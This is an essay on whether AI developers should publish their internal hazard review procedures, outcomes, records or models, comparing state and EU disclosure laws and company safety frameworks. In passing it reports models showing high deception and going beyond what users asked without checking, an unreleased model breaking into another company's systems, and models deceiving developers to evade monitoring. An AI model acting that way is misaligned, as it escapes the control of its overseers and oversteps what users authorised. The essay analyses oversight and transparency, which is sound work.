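# Should AI Developers Publish Their Internal Hazard Review Procedures or Only the Outcomes?

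## What a hazard review is and which parts can be published

A hazard review is the internal process an AI developer uses to decide whether a model, paper or dataset is too dangerous to build, use or release. Before releasing a large model, developers usually test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They then decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

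Many developers run their reviews under a safety framework, a published document that describes how they assess and manage severe risks from their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, lists twelve companies that had published one by March 2025, and some jurisdictions now legally require one. But a review also involves test questions, scores, minutes, a decision and the model itself. A developer can publish any of these and keep the rest private, so a call for "transparency" does not specify what the developer should publish.

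### One review from start to finish

In this example, a fictional company called Larch is about to release a model called Larch 3. The steps of its hazard review roughly follow OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The model, the numbers and the people are also fictional.

Larch's rules require staff to hold a hazard review for any model likely to be more capable than the last. OpenAI's triggers extend beyond new releases to powerful agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that only OpenAI's staff will use, and to major changes in an older model's availability, such as releasing its weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model.

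Larch's staff then test the model, starting with an automated test of 200 questions about why laboratory procedures fail. They decided beforehand that 70% correct would be a warning sign, and Larch 3 scores 74%. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because refusals would hide the model's abilities and a determined attacker might get around them. OpenAI does the same, but treats the result as a lower bound because someone may later find a way to get better performance from the model.

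Next, the staff compare the results with a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which the framework requires further safeguards or a halt. A model reaches Larch's threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological weapon. (OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is much the same, with the tools available in 2021 as the baseline.) The 70% mark is only a proxy for this, because a model might answer the questions well and still be little use to someone with no laboratory experience. So Larch pays for a slower study, in which forty people with basic training plan a harmless procedure of similar difficulty, half of them with the model's help. The half with the model do better, but the groups are so small that the difference could be due to chance.

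A yes or no can't be calculated from there, so somebody has to judge. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, reports that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. Larch does the same.

An internal group now makes a recommendation. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones. Larch's group has five members, who read one report on what the model can do and another on the planned safeguards. Four favour release with a filter that blocks dangerous biology requests. The fifth wants a two-week delay because testers had only three days to try to break the filter. The minutes record the vote and the objection.

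The chief executive sides with the four. OpenAI's group also only makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Larch's engineers switch on the filter and tighten security around the weights. Larch then puts the model on sale and publishes a system card with it, a report describing the model's tests, results and safeguards. The card lists the verdict as "threshold reached, released with safeguards" and leaves out the fifth member's objection.

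### The five publishable parts

Larch published one part of this review and a little of another. It could have published any of five.

| Part | What it is | At Larch | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The standing rules: what triggers a review, what staff test, which result counts as dangerous, who decides and who can overrule them | The threshold for help to novices; the chief executive's last word | Whether the rules are sound |
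| Test details | The questions, tasks, scoring and settings of a particular test | The 200 questions and the marking scheme | Whether the test measures the danger at all |
| Outcome | The verdict of one review and the results reported with it | "Threshold reached, released with safeguards"; the 74% score | What the company decided |
| Review record | The minutes, votes, dissents and reasons behind one outcome | The four-to-one vote; the complaint about the three days | How the reviewers dealt with doubts |
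| Artifact | The thing under review: a model, its weights, a paper, code or a dataset | Larch 3 | Whether the results hold up when someone else runs the tests |

People most often contrast publishing the procedure with publishing the outcome, but readers need both to see whether a company followed its own rules. Someone who has only Larch's procedure can object that a chief executive with sales targets should not have the last word on danger, but can't tell whether anyone at Larch obeyed the rules. If Larch published only the outcome, readers would know that it released the model with a filter, but not whether its rules called for a halt.

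In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its framework. The announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), described a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold and let other work resume under tighter controls. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI had already committed to halt further development of any model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which it had not yet written. Without knowing about that commitment, the pause and other restrictions could look like voluntary caution to someone reading the announcement.

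A reader with both the framework and the announcement can therefore ask whether the new controls amounted to the missing standard or whether work resumed without one. People outside the company needed the framework to form this question and the announcement to know that it had come up. OpenAI's later safety overview of GPT-6 Astra could help answer it. The overview lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of the model's full activity and an alignment check that a model must pass before internal use.

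The two together let an outsider check that Larch applied its threshold to a score of 74%. To check whether the 200 questions were any good, or whether another team would get the same score, the outsider also needs the test details and some access to the artifact.

### How the parts come apart

In practice, developers already publish some parts without others, and not always the same ones.

A developer can publish its review rules without publishing the results of each review. OpenAI's framework covers significant agents that the company deploys only internally, so such an agent can go through tests, a threshold decision and a recommendation. Yet OpenAI promises to publish results only for "major deployments", and reserves the right to redact or summarise them. Employees may ask for a summary of the results and the group's recommendation, but the framework offers the public nothing comparable.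 OpenAI can still choose to comment, as it did about Astra in August. When it does not, outsiders cannot tell whether the results were clean or worrying, or whether a review took place at all.

The reverse happened in September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model in the same line, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision earlier that day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about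 reporting its own actions.

The public knew the verdict and some of the reasons for it, but in Ray's account Jain did not say what standard the model had to meet. The capability thresholds in the April 2025 framework cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The framework also says that a well-aligned model should show "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception, but outsiders cannot tell from that phrase what result would count as a pass. OpenAI had announced in August that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour and that its approach would have to extend beyond the framework. Readers therefore knew that the standard had risen, but not whether GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short of it by a little or a lot, or whether an earlier model would have met it.

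Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provides an example of the third combination, a withheld model with a public review. In April 2026 it decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It gave a small number of partners access for defensive security work. Anthropic still published the model's *System Card* (2026), which is more than 240 pages long, and noted that it had never before published one for a model it was not making generally available.

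This is far more than OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6.1 Astra at the time of its decision. But Anthropic states in a footnote that the decision to withhold the model did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, so readers cannot check the decision against that policy, even though they can study the test results in detail. Most readers also cannot rerun the tests, because they do not have the model.

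### Four positions on what to publish

Universities and other research institutions have long had committees that judge hazards in private. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve research on human subjects. The board weighs the risks to participants against the likely benefits, and it can demand changes or refuse permission. Other committees decide whether a life-science project is dual use research of concern (DURC), meaning research whose results someone could directly misuse to do serious harm. They also decide what precautions such a project needs, which can include limits on what the scientists publish.

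For AI developers, people defend roughly four answers.

Some people want developers to publish their procedures, and the best reason is timing. When a rule is public before the verdict, it is hard for the company to bend it afterwards to suit a model it badly wants to sell, and critics can find flaws while there is still time to fix them. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic proposed a law that would require the largest developers to publish their frameworks and certify that they comply with them, with penalties for lying about compliance. It asked for system cards as well as procedures. A legal duty would also stop companies from withdrawing disclosures, which were voluntary at the time, as their models grew more powerful. A sceptic may worry that if the firms' own documents become the template for the law, the result will be regulatory capture, in which rules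 or their enforcement are shaped to serve the regulated firms instead of the public.

Others argue that developers should publish only outcomes. Customers and neighbours of the laboratory need to know whether a model is dangerous and what the company has done about it, and they can't learn either from a rulebook. Procedures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic argues against rigid government standards on the ground that evaluation methods become outdated within months. A company that knows critics and lawyers will hold it to every line also has a reason to write its rules loosely, whereas it could make them stricter if they were private. And a developer that knows exactly what a public rule requires can game it by satisfying the test without reducing the hazard.

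A third camp thinks the evidence matters most. A rule that staff must run a test and a verdict that the model passed it are only as reliable as the test itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, similarly complains that the evaluations matter but the framework contains almost nothing about them, so anyone who wants to judge them has to turn to the system cards. If half of Larch's 200 questions have answers in any textbook, an independent biologist would see that in an afternoon, but only with access to the questions. With enough test details, results and access to the model, outsiders can reach their own verdict without having to trust the company's rules or good faith. But a good set of questions about making weapons may itself be worth stealing, which makes it difficult to publish.

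Tiered disclosure responds to that difficulty by giving different parts of a hazard review to the public, auditors and governments. Its defenders accept that some material is too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish, but deny that only the company should see it. Versions of this already exist. For the purposes of the European Union's code of practice, OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the publicly available summary of a Safety & Security Framework. Companies usually redact, or remove, passages from published documents to protect security or trade secrets, but readers cannot tell whether a missing passage was dangerous or embarrassing. In its report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview acting against its developer's interests, Anthropic committed to asking internal and external reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. This lets people who did not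 make the redactions object to them, although the public still cannot see the missing passages.

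## What the law already requires developers to publish

California law already requires tiered disclosure. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, while some other reports go only to the state. New York and Illinois have passed laws modelled on SB 53 that take effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, developers can sign a code of practice that helps them show they comply with the EU's AI Act. In September 2026, six American companies signed an accord with the White House.

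None of these makes a developer publish its test questions. For the other parts of a hazard review, they require the following:

| Regime | Procedure | Outcome | Review record | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Public: the framework, and material changes within 30 days | Public: a summary at release. State only: summaries of risk from internal use | No duty | No duty |
| New York, RAISE Act | As California, but "in detail" | As California | No duty | No duty |
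| Illinois, SB 315 | Public: the framework, from 2028 | As California, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | No duty | No duty |
| EU code of practice | Regulator: the full framework. Public: at most a summary | Regulator: a full report on each model. Public: at most a summary | Regulator: the reasons for going ahead | Regulator can demand access |
| White House Accord | Public: a roadmap for safety controls | Board committee: auditors' reports | No duty | No duty |

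### What California makes public

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

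The act concerns only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Larch's biology threshold fits this definition, but a model that helped thousands of fraudsters steal a little each probably would not. The framework and release duties also apply only to models, so SB 53 does not require Larch to disclose a decision by its staff that a paper or dataset is too dangerous to publish.

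A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. The framework must also cover how the company reviews its assessments before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house. Larch would therefore have to publish its threshold for help to novices and give some account of how its five reviewers and chief executive reach a decision.

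But Larch would choose the threshold, and the act does not specify how precise it must be. The bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

SB 53 does require a company to follow the framework it publishes. This is why a complaint about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex could accuse the company of violating the law as well as its own commitments. The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large.

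Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for it. A company can therefore work under a changed rule for up to a month before anyone outside knows, and it is the first to judge whether a change is material.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card that contains the required information satisfies the requirement.

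Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Sharing it mainly so that someone can develop or evaluate it does not count. As long as OpenAI had not given GPT-6.1 Astra to outside users, it did not have to publish a report when it shelved the model. Anthropic may have had to publish one on Claude Mythos Preview, even though the model never went on general sale, because partners used it for defensive security work, which looks like deployment. That report could have been far shorter than the 240 pages Anthropic published.

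### What a California developer can leave out

SB 53 allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years. Readers of a redacted framework should therefore learn whether the developer is claiming a trade secret or a danger to the public. They cannot check the claim, and the act does not require anyone else to check it routinely.

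A company can also leave details out without redacting them. The report at release need only contain summaries, and the company doesn't have to justify leaving a detail out of a summary. If Larch wrote that its safeguards had "undergone testing" but didn't mention that testers had only three days, readers would see no redaction to ask about.

The law offers some protection against misleading summaries. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

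### What only the state sees

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets, and are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

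Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the listed incidents involve harm that has already happened, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The public will see only anonymised, aggregated information about these incidents, in a yearly report due from January 2027.

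The act also protects dissenting reviewers who report concerns to the government. Developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks for going to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. If Larch's framework had promised two weeks of testing, the fifth reviewer could report that testers got three days. Without such a promise, the reviewer would need grounds to think the release itself was dangerous. This protection does not cover telling a newspaper, and reports to the authorities are exempt from public records requests.

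### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 followed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) based its recommendations on the principle of "trust but verify".

*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind disclosure requirements. Because AI changes so quickly, lawmakers who write detailed rules now may entrench ones that do not work, while those who wait for better evidence may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Developers have much of the relevant expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use what they learn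 to write better rules later.

On this account, publishing the frameworks is partly a way for officials to learn which approaches work. If ten companies publish ten ways of setting a biology threshold, officials can compare them before making any one compulsory. They can do this only if the frameworks are specific enough to compare, and the Carnegie report lists the level of detail among the choices California faces as it implements the act.

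SB 53 also provides weaker verification than the slogan "trust but verify" suggests. The state receives company-written summaries, incident reports and employee tips, but the act does not assign any official to inspect a company's tests. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that an earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped the audits to meet opponents' concerns, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI has since asked for a tougher version of the act. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the act a critical first step and want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

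### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally required an annual independent audit, with a redacted report for the public, and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Amendments signed in March 2026 removed both provisions and brought most of the act into line with California's law.

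The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, still differs from SB 53 in some ways. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while SB 53 does not include the words "in detail". The difference in wording may not matter much, since Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* treats the two framework duties as identical. New York also requires incident reports within 72 hours, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. Large developers must file statements about their ownership, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed.

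New York's most important addition for disclosure is a power to make further rules. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so New York could ask for more detailed results, for example, without passing another law. Cooley notes that California's agency has no similar authority.

Illinois brought back the audit with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that the results must be public. The audits and the duty to have a framework both begin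 in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The later date for frameworks makes little practical difference, because California already requires them from companies of the same size.

An auditor at Larch could examine more than the published summary and check whether staff ran the tests that the framework promised. That would fill a gap in SB 53. But a company can comply fully with a poor rule, and an auditor checking compliance need not assess whether 200 questions about laboratory procedures measure danger well.

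### What Europe sends to the regulator

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires signatories to disclose much more to the regulator than the American laws do. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, which could cause large-scale harm.

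A signatory gives its full, unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It also submits a report on each model, with evaluation results and random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the tests. In the report, the company must justify its view that the risks are acceptable and describe how it decided to go ahead. European officials could therefore learn much of what Larch kept out of its system card, although the code does not specifically require minutes or a count of votes. The Commission can also demand access to a model under the AI Act to evaluate it.

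The public is entitled to see much less than the regulator. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove material that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is one such summary. Californians have a firmer right to a published framework than people in France do, but the regulator that covers France sees far more of the review.

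### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is mainly about checks inside companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

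*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

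Only the roadmap is plainly meant for the public among these commitments, and its timetable for future controls is neither a procedure nor an outcome. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes the signatories as writing that companies should develop AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". Audit reports that go to a board committee give the public little basis for that trust unless companies choose to release them.

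The federal government has also said little about its own reviews. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, and officials completed the framework by August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not comment on whether it would publish it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release it.

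According to Cooley, the White House was urging Congress in March 2026 to override the state laws. If Congress did so, companies would lose their legal duty to publish frameworks and release reports. The accord would be a poor substitute because it has no equivalent requirement.

### What developers still decide

If Larch were large enough for SB 53 to apply fully, it would have to publish a framework, follow it and summarise its assessment of Larch 3 at release. It could still decide how precisely to define its threshold and whether to announce a change before it took effect. In the release report, it could print the 74% score beside the 70% warning mark or describe the result in more general terms. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practices in these reports.

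Larch could keep the four-to-one vote and the complaint about the three days private. If it had shelved the model, it could have said nothing about it. It could also say nothing about a paper or dataset that its staff judged too dangerous to release. It could show the 200 questions to an independent biologist, publish them or keep them secret. In the United States, it could also decide how much of this to show officials beyond the summaries and incident reports that the states require.

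## Publishing the rules and every change to them

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have each published a safety framework and then revised it. To hold a company to its procedure, outsiders need to know the current rules and what changed since the last version. The current rules are easy to find, but the changes are harder to spot because the companies' own accounts of a revision often omit them.

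### What the current frameworks reveal

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since 8 July, lists four capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. The first two are helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and replacing the rare experts needed to make new ones. The third is having enough trust and access inside an important institution to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, and the fourth is automating research, especially AI research.

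The research threshold is the most exact. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. A doubling in the pace of AI progress also meets the threshold if automation plausibly explains it. But the policy has no equivalent of Larch's 70% mark. Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

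The policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold and, separately, what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do, but it does not commit to following the more ambitious industry recommendations alone.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 of April 2025, also has some exact thresholds. For example, a model is at the Critical level for AI self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. But the framework does not give the warning scores that staff set for its automated tests.

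The two documents describe the rest of the procedure in similar detail:

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts an assessment | The calendar (a Risk Report every three to six months) and any significantly more capable public model | Any new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold |
| Who advises | In-house experts, staff who criticise the draft and, usually, outside experts | The Safety Advisory Group |
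| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership |
| Who can relax a requirement | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve if the case for going ahead leans heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose | The leadership can reject the group's advice, and OpenAI can lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
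| What the company promises to publish | Risk Reports, with a notice of each redaction | The scope of testing, the results and the reasons for each major deployment, in summary if necessary |
| What stays inside | The unredacted reports and the staff's criticisms | The reports to the advisory group and the record of its reasoning |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out Anthropic's policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that helps oversee the company.

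The rules on exceptions are useful to outsiders because they show what to look for. OpenAI can lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if it publicly acknowledges the change, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic has no formal waiver for most of its plans. It must track noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in a Risk Report and report them, generally in a later Risk Report, so the public may learn of an exception months after Anthropic makes it.

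Anthropic shares the full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. It must also give them to an outside reviewer when a model has crossed the research threshold and the redactions would keep readers from judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of all or part of a report at other times, but that review may be private. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing the findings.

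OpenAI's framework had fallen behind its practice by the autumn of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August, after an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The existing version, from April 2025, says OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, placed Astra at that level for cybersecurity and still linked to the April 2025 version.

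Meanwhile, OpenAI was announcing new rules outside its Preparedness Framework, so someone who read only that document would have missed them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes a monitoring system that checks everything a model writes and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It takes about 20% more computing power, and OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its most capable models. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, and mentioned that a framework to codify these practices was still in progress.

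They would also have missed part of OpenAI's approach to persuasion. The Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025, but the company's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and for loss of control.

Google DeepMind's framework, at version 3.1 since April 2026, has become less clear about who makes decisions. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise these documents, reports that the previous version replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". Outsiders could no longer tell which body would rule on a dangerous model. That version also let Google DeepMind weigh a model's risk against that of competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Version 3.1 strengthened ten commitments and weakened six.

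xAI is a weaker case. Until June 2026, its framework contained a test that anyone could understand: to be acceptable for deployment, a model had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. That was a low bar, but outsiders could run the benchmark and check. The June version instead has xAI apply "systemic risk acceptance criteria", with a margin of security, to determine whether each risk is acceptable. Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other explanation from xAI for this revision or for the three before it.

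### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI tried to measure how much such documents commit a company to. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. For each of the 780 resulting scores, they published the passages behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can dispute individual scores.

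Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have done far better by copying their competitors. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest for governance, at 20% versus 75%.

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers nobody had yet thought of. All twelve scored below 25% on stating their risk tolerance, which is how likely and how severe a harm they are prepared to accept. Their frameworks tended to rely on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The plans for preventing loss of control over a model mostly described open research problems.

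Companies scored no better on oversight of their decision-makers. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto, and that companies used phrases like "may consider" for actions as serious as pausing development.

A low score does not show that a company is careless, because the researchers scored what each document commits the company to. A company with thorough habits and a thin framework would score badly, while one that ignored its detailed framework would score well. The researchers checked whether each commitment was present, not how good it was, and they accept that the scoring involves judgement. The benchmark is also demanding, and they note that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation.

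The scores are also out of date. At least six of the twelve companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have since issued new versions, and Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that it completely rewrote two months later. A single score also can't show whether a company's commitments are getting stronger or weaker. Stelling and colleagues noticed that some commitments had weakened between versions, and warned that without a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat.

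### How much of a revision developers report

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, set out to count the changes that developers do not report. Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks and anything each company published to explain a revision. Some companies published a blog post, and others published a list of changes. Anthropic sometimes published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every insertion and deletion. Zhu then compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies and traced 710 commitments through them.

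A commitment here is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether with "must" or only with "may". A change to one is "material" if it alters at least one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment
- the threshold or trigger
- who acts
- how strongly the wording binds the company
- what the company discloses
- what happens after a given result

Rewording that leaves a commitment equally strong does not count. If a change makes a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counts it as weaker.

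The next question is whether the company reported the change. A change is announced if someone who read only the company's account of the revision would know that the commitment changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment or its general area but not what happened to it. It is silent if the account mentions neither the commitment nor its general area.

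OpenAI silently made a material change to one of the commitments in its framework. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases". The nearest equivalent in version 2 is a clause on independent evaluation, which says that if OpenAI deems that a deployment warrants deeper testing, it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". This commitment is weaker because OpenAI now decides whether outsiders test a model at all, and the clause does not mention governments. Neither the twelve numbered items in the changelog for version 2 nor the announcement mentions outside access.

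Other changes are easier to find. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI-driven research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In September 2025 it replaced this with acceleration "from historical rates". It announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, which directs readers to the right part of the document but doesn't tell them that the 2x figure was removed. Zhu counts this as partly announced. Meta stated plainly that its rule for models at "high" risk had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so that change counts as announced, although it also weakened the rule.

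Zhu calculates two rates from these counts. The strict rate treats a partly announced change as unreported, and the lenient rate gives the company credit for it:

- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

These figures cover only the eight pairs for which the company published some account. xAI published no account for its four pairs, so they have no rate. For the other companies, a reader who relied on the official summary would have had no hint of three in ten changes, and only a rough idea of where to look for another third.

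Longer explanations did not reliably identify more of the changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0, its February 2026 rewrite, ran to more than 14,000 words. Anthropic (2026) said the new version included measures to increase transparency and accountability, and explained why the company was loosening commitments that had applied regardless of what competitors did. But by the strict measure, the account did not identify 58 of 86 material changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's list of changes for version 3.1 was 358 words long and had the best strict rate of the eight, at 48%.

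Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them, or moved them to another document or a non-binding section. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, a third of them from a single revision by Meta. Including them lowers the share to a little under half of all material changes.

Companies also reported weakenings less often than strengthenings. By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings went unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, so developers were about as likely to say nothing about either kind of change. But when they did mention a weakening, they were more likely to name the general subject without saying that the promise had been weakened. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide this, since the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have added.

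### How far to trust the count

The study's most serious weakness is that no human other than its author, Zhu, coded the changes independently. A Claude model did the first pass through all 710 commitments. Zhu reviewed 244 of these individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45. Claude models also did the three repeat runs, a blind recoding of the disputed cases and a second coding of 50 commitments. The models might all make the same mistakes, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies under study.

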